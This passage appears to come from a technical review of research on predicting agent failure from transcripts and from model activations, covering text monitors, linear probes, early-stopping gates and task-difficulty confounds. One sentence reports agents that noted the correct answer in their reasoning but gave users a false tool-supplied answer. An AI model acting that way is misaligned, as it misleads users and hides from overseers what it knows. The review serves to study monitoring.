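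In another test, the monitor received the issue text without the agent's recent steps. At a 5% false-positive rate, this reduced the share of failures caught from 30.5% to 22.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 39.8% to 39.0% for a monitor trained on Qwen3.5-9B's own runs. Recent steps mattered more at higher false-positive rates. At low rates, the monitor may therefore mostly pick out issues that look hard from the start.

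### Blaming the right part of a failed run

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a failed run contains evidence of failure. Three language models rated each turn in failed conversations and agent runs. Across five datasets, they rated only 4.7–11.3% of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came 59–84% of the way through on average. The models had access to the outcomes, so even these turns may not have looked alarming at the time.

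Their monitor uses weak supervision, learning which turns matter with only final outcomes as labels. It gives each turn $k$ a risk score $s_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, where the weights sum to 1, and predicts failure from the weighted sum $\sum_k \pi_k s_k$. A turn can raise the prediction a lot only if both its risk and its weight are high. The weights depend on the whole run, so a second model learns to approximate them from the history so far. The monitor combines the strongest evidence so far with an ordinary predictor trained on outcome labels.

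With a simple threshold, this raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations. Accuracy rose only about two percentage points on the two agent datasets, from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld. Much of the benefit may therefore be specific to conversations.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, changed the labels instead. They used a language model to search each failed run for the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They labelled histories before this error as on track and later ones as heading for failure. In 80% of 150 test cases, the model's choice was within one step of a human annotator's.

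With a warning threshold of 0.5, predictors trained on these labels stopped 28% of successful runs, compared with 87–93% for predictors trained on final outcomes. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because outcome labels mark more histories as failures, which raises all the scores. A higher threshold for the outcome-trained predictors would also have reduced false stops. The two kinds of predictor also estimate different things, since a hard task can have a high chance of failure before the agent makes any mistake.

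The predictors use observable signals, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages. Some also sample the agent's next decision ten times and measure how much the answers vary. With a limit of stopping at most 5% of successful runs, the best versions caught 24.2% of failures on WebArena-Lite and 22.6% on Online-Mind2Web, two sets of web tasks. With a 20% limit, they caught about 44% on both. A stop counted only if it came at or after the labelled error. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same runs, so performance on new runs could be lower.

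Labels from decisive errors can introduce a different shortcut. If failed runs contribute only late histories, a model can predict failure from the step number alone. To prevent this, *Dream2Discern* (2026) trains on equal numbers of successful and failed histories that end at the same step.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a run will end in failure within a chosen number of steps. A horizon of three steps labels only the last few histories of a failed run as positive, which avoids blaming the whole run without having to locate the error. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but labels more histories as positive when they show no sign of trouble. A short horizon partly turns the task into predicting when a run will end.

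PrefixGuard uses a small recurrent network to process the text of each step and update a running summary of the history. Huang and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking measure that depends on how often warnings are correct. On four benchmarks, PrefixGuard's average lead over the strongest comparison method was 12.0–21.9 percentage points. With a nominal limit of 10% false alarms, it detected 56.1–93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a judge without training for this task, did far worse.

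These results are not directly comparable with FailFast's. Huang and colleagues split their data by run instead of by task, so the monitor's training data could have included other attempts at the test tasks. They did not measure the monitor's performance on new tasks or agents.

### Predicting outcomes from patterns of activity

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, built a monitor from decision trees instead of a language model to cut the cost of benchmarking agents. One set of trees predicts success and another predicts failure, both from counts of edits and errors, the text of the run and, where available, the reference solution. They labelled each partial history with the run's final outcome and weighted the histories so that long runs don't count more than short ones. If neither prediction is confident enough, the run continues.

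EarlyEval saved 13–26% of steps on three benchmarks, and 89–97% of its early predictions were correct. Predictions of failure were reliable on all three, but predictions of success were reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. Each test used an agent absent from the training data, but that data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks. This setup suits benchmarks, where such attempts already exist, but it does not show that the method would work on a new request from a user.

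*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces a run to a sequence of activity types, such as searching, editing and running code. It builds a map of which activity follows which, with one state for each activity and one for the start, for a total of 7–43 states. A classifier then predicts the run's outcome from how often the run visited each state, how many errors occurred there, and how unusual its transitions were. On completed runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.941 for τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 0.799 for the coding agent SWE-agent.

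The live version was much weaker. It stopped SWE-agent runs after 32% of their length on average and had an F1 score of 0.904, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The reported figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of successful runs. Its features had an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) instead sets its checkpoints by the number of turns so far, which is available during a live run.

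### Why a good ranking is not enough

A live monitor checks its score after every step, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a successful run has a 5% chance of crossing the warning threshold at each step. If the steps were independent, a 50-step run would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower. The threshold still has to be set for whole runs, as in FailFast.

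Neither AUROC nor calibration averaged over all steps can show whether a threshold is suitable. If a monitor used the exact value of $q_t$ and stopped each run when the probability of failure first reached 80%, at least 80% of the stopped runs would have failed, however often it checked. An imperfect score doesn't guarantee this, because the first reading above the threshold is often too high due to random error.

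The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) may show this effect. It was trained on runs cut off at random points, and it stops a run when it assigns success or failure a probability above 80%. Its predictions were correct for only 74–77% of the runs it stopped.

Raghu and colleagues propose a trajectory proper score that evaluates the forecast at every step. If $F_t$ is the forecast probability of success at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the score is

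$$\mathrm{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,S(F_t,Y)$$

The weights $w_t$ are positive, fixed in advance and add up to 1. The main version gives earlier steps more weight (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a three-step run). $S$ is a strictly proper score, meaning that forecasting the true probability gives the best result on average. One example is the logarithmic score, which is $\ln F_t$ for a success and $\ln(1-F_t)$ for a failure. If the true chance of success is 70%, forecasting 70% scores −0.61 on average, while forecasting 95% scores −0.93.

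Honest forecasts have the best expected score at each step, and the weights are positive, so the expected total is highest only when $F_t = q_t$ at every step, even though the forecasts within a run are related and share one outcome. Simpler measures lack this property. For example, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores only the last, average or lowest of a run's forecasts. Raghu and colleagues show that scoring the average or lowest value can make honest forecasts do worse than dishonest ones.

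Across 201 τ²-bench runs, Gemma 4 31B mostly stated confidences of 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating these forecasts changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the trajectory score by 5.67. The original forecasts scored 5.66 below a forecast that always gave the overall success rate, and the recalibrated ones scored 0.008 above it. Recalibration therefore corrected the scale of the forecasts, but they still contained almost no information about which runs would succeed. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, which probably explains most of the gap between the original and recalibrated forecasts.

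Unfinished runs complicate the evaluation. On WebShop, 145 of the 308 runs that did not end in formatting errors reached the step limit without a known outcome. These runs were three times as long as the completed runs, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Raghu and colleagues can include such runs by assuming that a fixed limit gives no extra information about the outcome. This assumption does not hold when a monitor stops runs because they look likely to fail.

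## Predicting failure from a model's internal activations

A text-based monitor such as FailFast evaluates a run using only its text. The agent's model processes the whole history to choose its next action, and some of the information it computes may never appear in its text or token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover such information from the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

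A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. An activation here is that list at one token after one layer. Building a probe that predicts failure takes four steps:

1. Let the agent attempt many tasks, and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Choose a layer and a token, and record the activation there in every run. For example, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, use the last token of the agent's action in each round, after layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B.
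3. Fit a weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates failed runs from successful ones.
4. Test the probe on tasks that do not appear in its training data.

For an activation $x$, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and $b = -0.3$. The sum is 0.96 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.46, which gives a 61% chance of failure. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily pick up patterns that hold only in its training runs.

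Researchers put all attempts at a task in either the training set or the test set, because activations also carry information about the task text. If eight attempts at one task were split between the two sets, the probe could learn to recognize the task and how it usually ends. Keeping the attempts together prevents this, although the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. The layer also has to be chosen using data separate from the test runs, because the score of whichever layer does best on those runs will overstate how well it predicts failure.

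### Information that the model does not express

This work tests the hypothesis that a model may encode that it is failing without stating so in its output. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to earlier research on models' knowledge of their own correctness. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models, when asked directly, can predict whether their answers are right. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found signs of truthfulness in models' activations. Later work predicted correctness from the activations on a question alone. This worked well for factual questions but achieved an AUROC of only about 0.6–0.7 on school maths.

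Agents sometimes fail to report a problem even when their reasoning mentions it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false tool results. When web search results contained plausible errors, the models repeated the false answer in 56% of cases where they could answer correctly without the tool. Some agents questioned the result and stated the correct answer in their reasoning, then gave the user the false one. A probe might detect such a conflict when the reasoning is hidden or doesn't mention it.

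But a probe can't reveal facts about the environment that are missing from the history, because the model computes its activations from that history. In the postage example, even an ideal probe could not show that `weights.py` still returns grams.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

Lugoloobi and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained probes to predict whether it would solve a maths or programming problem, and chose the layer and token on validation data. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B on three sets of maths problems, where the model answered each problem five times and the most common answer counted. The text baseline uses only the words in the question:

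| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | Text baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, perhaps because more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the reasoning. The information may also take a form that a weighted sum can't capture, since a small neural network reached 0.76 at high reasoning effort. On programming problems, the words alone predicted the outcome about as well as the probe did. For one small coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and the words alone scored 0.86. For another model, the probe scored 0.81 and the words alone scored 0.83.

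The probes partly reflect difficulty specific to the model. At every effort level, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on competition problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

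A probe that gives every attempt at the same problem the same score is useful for choosing a model, but it can't detect that one attempt has gone wrong.

### Locating the failing step in a chain of reasoning

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find where an attempt goes wrong, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. They had the model continue several times from each of many points in every failed attempt and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They counted an attempt as recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point or a later one succeeded.

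They first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that they would credit a probe with using information beyond the text only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the classifier's, and the difference was smaller than that for both models.

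The probe also missed many failures. The table shows how often it gave a wrong attempt at least a 50% chance of being correct, even at the last step:

| Type of failed attempt | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Recoverable until one particular step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

For the 8B model, the probe therefore did worse on attempts that a single step had ruined than on attempts that could still have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same activations did better on the ruined attempts than on the others, so the pattern is not fixed by what the model encodes.

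The researchers trained another probe to locate the decisive step, where an attempt becomes unrecoverable. They compared it with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through, which is a strong baseline because decisive steps usually come late. For the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the decisive step 46.3% of the time, and the rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, although averaging five probes gave a lead of 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions. For the 8B model, the one type of probe they tested reached 42.9% at best, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

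These results do not rule out a better probe. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so many labels may be a few steps off. For about half of the attempts, the activation recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

### What activations reveal about an agent's work

Probes on a coding agent's activations can recover some information about the state of its program. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran the tests after every edit in more than 22,000 runs by two open models, then trained probes to predict whether the current code passed. Probes on middle layers did best, with AUROC reaching 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B and about 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. When the researchers shuffled the labels, AUROC fell to 0.5, the level expected by chance.

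At the start of a run, the agent has not yet fixed the issue, so a probe can gain accuracy just by detecting whether the agent has edited any code. Shuffling the labels does not test for this.

Silva and colleagues also predicted whether the code would pass several steps later. On one benchmark, AUROC for Laguna fell from 0.77 for the current code to about 0.55 for the code 25 steps ahead, and on the other it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The activations therefore contain some information about future results, but only a little about distant ones.

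In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) averaged a model's activations from the end of each action and trained a probe on that average to predict the outcome of the whole run. The probe's AUROC was 0.65–0.84 across three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks, compared with 0.45–0.70 for token probabilities. In eight of nine comparisons, it also beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses observable features of the run. The probe needs the complete run, so it can't give early warning. The runs tested had at most ten turns.

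### Stopping runs in the first few rounds

Ruan and colleagues used probes to stop agents early. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and on WebShop. They ran each model 800 times in each environment, with several attempts at every task. A separate probe for each of the first six rounds predicted whether the run would eventually fail.

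On TextCraft, the probes had a first-round AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 by the third, while Llama's stayed near chance through the second round. The first-round probe is applied to the agent's action before the environment replies, so its prediction can reflect only the task and that action. Some of the early signal is therefore probably task difficulty.

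After each round, a gate stops the run if the probe's predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. The main danger is stopping runs that would have succeeded, so the user chooses the share of successful runs to keep, called the recall target. Setting each gate's threshold separately does not guarantee that the whole series meets this target. If two gates each let 98% of successful runs through, together they keep 98% if they would stop the same runs, but only 96% if they would stop different ones.

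The researchers therefore chose all six thresholds together:

1. Using 20% of the tasks, they calculated how strict each gate could be while still letting through a given share of successful runs, such as 95%, with 95% confidence.
2. They allowed six possible shares for each gate, which gives 46,656 combinations, and simulated every one on another 20% of the tasks.
3. Among the combinations that beat the recall target by at least two percentage points, they picked the one that saved the most tokens. If none qualified, the system stopped no runs.
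4. They measured the results on the remaining 60% of the tasks, and repeated the whole procedure for 20 random splits.

The table shows the average share of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best system that can stop a run in only one round:

| Environment and model | Six gates, 90% target | Single gate, 90% target | Six gates, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
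| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

These systems combined activations with a few simple observable features, such as token probabilities, length and the number of error messages, but activations alone worked equally well. At the 95% target, they saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while the observable features alone saved 9.9%. Ruan and colleagues did not compare their probes with a trained text monitor like FailFast, so the result doesn't show that good early warnings require access to activations.

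### What it takes to guarantee the recall target

On average, the gates stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target share of successful runs, but individual splits could do worse. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell below the 90% target in 4 of 20 splits.

A formal guarantee, which Ruan and colleagues call a certificate, requires fresh data. The user fixes the thresholds, collects new runs and counts how many of the successful ones survive every gate. If the true recall is $\rho$, the chance that all $n$ successful runs survive is $\rho^n$. Even when none are lost, 95% confidence supports a target only up to the value where this chance is 5%:

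$$\rho_{\max} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 114 successful runs, the limit is $0.05^{1/114} \approx 0.974$, no matter how good the probe is. A 98% target needs at least 149 successful runs, and a 99% target needs 299.

Each wrongly stopped run lowers the limit. With 114 successful runs, a system could wrongly stop at most five and still certify a 90% target, so it would have to keep about 96% of them. The systems that saved 60.2% of tokens kept close to 90%, so certifying that target would probably require stricter criteria for stopping and save fewer tokens. Ruan and colleagues report no certified system, and the savings in the table depend on the two-point margin.

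The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those in later use. Eight attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so one attempt at each of many tasks would make a better certification sample.

A shortage of successful runs also limited the savings on ALFWorld's household tasks. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 of 477 runs, the gates saved 10.7% of tokens at the 95% target and kept 94.3% of successful runs. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 runs, too few to set strict thresholds safely, so the gates saved only 2.4% of tokens even though its probe had an AUROC of 0.764. At Qwen3-1.7B's success rate, collecting the 299 successes needed for a 99% certificate would take about 1,350 runs.

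### Finding the failing step in an agent transcript

Probes can also help diagnose a run after it has failed. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, had models read transcripts of failed multi-agent runs and identify the earliest step that caused the failure. The model reading a transcript need not be one of the agents that produced it.

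For each step, the researchers recorded the activation at its last token. They trained a probe to give the labelled failing step a high score and the others a low one, and took the highest-scoring step as the answer. They tested seven small open models on two sets of transcripts, which averaged 9 and 29 steps. The table gives the range across models for how often each method found the exact step:

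| Method | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Small models, probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Small models, grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Larger closed models, prompting | 43–52% | 25–39% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models encode the failing step but fail to report it. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. A probe may have learned where in a transcript failures usually occur, and the study has no baseline that uses position alone. The researchers also do not state how they chose among the layers. The percentages are based on only 63 short and 28 long test transcripts.

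Grafting provides stronger evidence that the information is usable. It finds attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that tend to attend to the failing step, and other heads that strongly influence the answer. It then steers the second group towards the step that most of the first group attend to. Grafting beat the best prompting method for every small model on both sets. However, it needs labelled examples to find the right heads, and prompting the best closed model worked better than either technique.

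### Access, transfer and use

A probe on an agent's own activations requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't give. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* notes that the acting model is unavailable even for most public collections of agent runs. An open model can read a closed agent's transcript, as in the attribution study, but the open model's activations reflect only what it has inferred from the text. Recording activations also adds overhead, and Ruan and colleagues measured savings in tokens rather than time or money.

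Each model needs its own probe, because the same position in two models' activations can mean different things. Probes for code correctness transferred fairly well between two software benchmarks, with AUROC falling from 0.71–0.84 to 0.63–0.78. Ruan and colleagues retrained their probes for each environment and did not test transfer. High scores across many tasks also do not show that a probe can recognize a failing run, since *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found early probes weak at separating runs of the same task.

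A probe can recover information that the model does not use. Silva and colleagues did not test whether the agents' edits depended on the information the probes found. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which altering two models' activations along the direction identified by a correctness probe did not consistently improve accuracy. An outside monitor can still use such information to stop a run, but making it more prominent inside the model may not help the agent correct its mistake.

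## Telling a failing run apart from a hard task

A monitor can predict failure because it detects that a run is going wrong, or because it recognizes that the task is hard. Most published AUROCs don't separate the two, since they compare runs of many tasks. Knowing how hard a task is can help someone decide whether to start it, but it doesn't help them tell whether one attempt at it is going worse than another.

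### A predictor that never sees the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two tasks from the software project Django. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives it the task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

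The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. In the remaining pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 overall, but 0.50 within each task.

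The postage change is also an easy task that most attempts would complete, so this kind of predictor would give the attempt with the failed edit the same low risk as the others.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues call one model's attempts at one task a unit. Pooled AUROC ($A_{\text{pool}}$) uses every pair of a failed and a successful run, and within-task AUROC ($A_{\text{within}}$) uses only pairs from the same unit. They are related by

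$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_u}{\left(\sum_u P_u\right)\left(\sum_u N_u\right)}$$

where $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC for pairs from different units, and $w$ is the share of pairs from the same unit. Unit $u$ contains $P_u$ failures and $N_u$ successes. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99.

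The share $w$ of comparisons that are between runs of the same task shrinks as a benchmark grows, because more of the other runs come from different tasks. If one model attempts every task equally often, $w$ is at most one divided by the number of tasks, and it is lower when failure rates differ between tasks. For a model that attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times, $w$ was 0.068%. Raising within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then increase pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

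### How well difficulty alone predicts failure

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used four collections of runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The last one comes from the research by Silva and colleagues on coding agents' activations:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Agent models | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22% |
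| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 22% |
| Silva and colleagues (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B | 41%, 35% |

The main control was a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. That is as high as the best result Cho and colleagues reported for their Automata monitor, although on different tasks. Within a task, the oracle's AUROC is 0.5 by design.

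The oracle needs past attempts, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor that used only the text of the software issue and the name of the repository did much worse, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.6 on both coding collections. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the task's subject area and the difficulty level set by the benchmark's designers reached 0.826. Predictors that used the early part of the current run reached 0.73–0.75 pooled, but only 0.50–0.54 within tasks. A developer choosing by pooled AUROC would therefore pick the predictor based on subject area and difficulty, which can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

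### Testing monitors on repeated attempts

The researchers then measured how well several monitors separate failed from successful attempts at the same task. They trained their own predictors on visible behaviour, such as message lengths, errors and repetition. They also rebuilt Automata from its published description and checked that it matched the original result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799). Finally, they tested Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval monitor using its released features.

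| Predictor and collection | Part of the run used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, SWE-agent | 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour, SWE-agent | 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour, SWE-agent | 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour, SWE-rebench | 2–20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Automata, SWE-agent | 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval, SWE-rebench | None | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
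| EarlyEval, SWE-rebench | Whole run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

EarlyEval's high score before the agent has acted can only come from the task. This does not undermine its intended use in benchmarking, where a task's difficulty is useful information.

Activation probes did no better. The researchers trained linear probes on four layers of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The activations did contain detailed information about the repository and the run's length so far. On Laguna's runs, a baseline that used only length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four turn counts, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50.

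These results show that the early signal is weak, but they do not show that it is absent. The Laguna experiment was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53. It also left out runs too long to fit in memory. The results cover only two open models, and a nonlinear probe might find information that the linear probes missed.

### Later steps and weaker agents

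Failing runs become easier to recognize as they progress, at least in some collections. Comparing early and late scores can mislead because short runs drop out along the way, so EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. This is consistent with Lee, who compared attempts at the same task and could detect a difference in tool use only three quarters of the way through.

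Training on pairs of attempts at the same task helped only modestly early in a run, giving an AUROC of 0.547 after five turns. Wang and colleagues also train their FailFast monitor on such pairs, but it cannot raise an alarm during the first 20 steps.

Failures were harder to detect in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, capability and within-task AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.66. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. On the SWE-agent tasks, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. The models differ in more than capability, so capability may not be the cause. Perhaps weaker agents more often fail through visible loops and errors, while stronger ones fail through mistaken beliefs that leave few traces.

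### Checkpoints that reveal how a run will end

Cho and colleagues tested Automata at fixed fractions of each run's final length. A quarter of an 80-turn run is 20 turns and a quarter of a 20-turn run is 5, so the amount of history at the checkpoint indicates the final length.

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on their reconstruction. AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed turn number that gave the monitor about as much history. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Much of the apparent early signal therefore came from the choice of checkpoint.

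### The same problem in reasoning traces

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that difficulty also inflates the apparent accuracy of predictions about reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct using only the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had just one other attempt. Published probes of reasoning models' activations score between 0.79 and 0.95.

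Bulut then closely reconstructed one of those probes, which predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. The original study had one attempt per problem, so $w$ was zero and its AUROC could measure only differences between problems. The new data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems by a 7-billion-parameter model. Pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested up to 512 tokens.

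Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained after removing the average differences between problems reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. A separate analysis found a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. These results come from one small model on maths problems, but *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for a score based on token probabilities. That score's AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of traces from different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found that predictors did much worse when ranking answers to the same question.

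### Other results that may reflect difficulty

Several other favourable results may partly reflect task difficulty. The researchers did not report AUROC within individual tasks, so this is an inference from how they calculated their scores.

Ruan and colleagues, who used probes to stop runs in the first few rounds, had 800 runs of 100 or 200 tasks for each model, so at most 1% of the first-round comparisons could be between attempts at the same task. Task difficulty could also explain why AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.90 over three rounds for one model on WebShop. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, but the model may learn how hard a shopping request is only when it sees the search results.

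Li and colleagues also pooled questions when they evaluated confidence at the end of a run, which had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Disagreement between the eight final answers to each question had an AUROC of 0.78–0.84 for the two models tested. Every attempt at a question gets the same disagreement score, so the score can't distinguish one attempt from another. Differences in difficulty between questions could therefore account for much of the 0.85.

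Late confidence also seems to reflect the individual run, and not only the question's difficulty. When Li and colleagues split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by question difficulty, confidence five steps after the last change of search direction had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82 at every level. Questions within a level can still vary in difficulty, but less than across the whole set.

Li and colleagues also had another model, GLM-5.1, look for repeated failed searches in the same agent's unfinished runs. Halfway through a run, its findings predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. Hard questions are likely to cause failed searches in every attempt, so this advantage may also come from the questions' difficulty.

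Some studies can't tell a failing run from a hard task. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only one run per task, so there are no other attempts at the same task to compare it with. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted correct answers from the first fifth of a reasoning trace with an AUROC of 0.77–0.88. But it had only three attempts at each of 86 questions, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong.

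### How accurate a monitor has to be

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested how useful monitoring is in practice by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A policy repeatedly chooses an unsolved task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, along with the run's actual token use and outcome. If the monitor stops the run, only the tokens used so far count against the budget. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible.

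The choice of tasks made a large difference to how many were solved with 2 million tokens. Using Qwen3.6-35B's runs, working through the tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking them by Laguna-XS.2's success rate divided by Qwen's average token use solved 167, and a policy given Qwen's true success rates solved 173. The token averages came from the complete record, so a real system starting without it would probably do worse.

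Stopping runs with the Automata monitor did not help. On Laguna's runs, a policy that already chose tasks by their estimated success rate and cost solved 0.6–4.2 fewer tasks on average with the monitor than without it, depending on the budget, though the difference could be due to chance. Using the monitor without choosing tasks was no better than working through them in turn.

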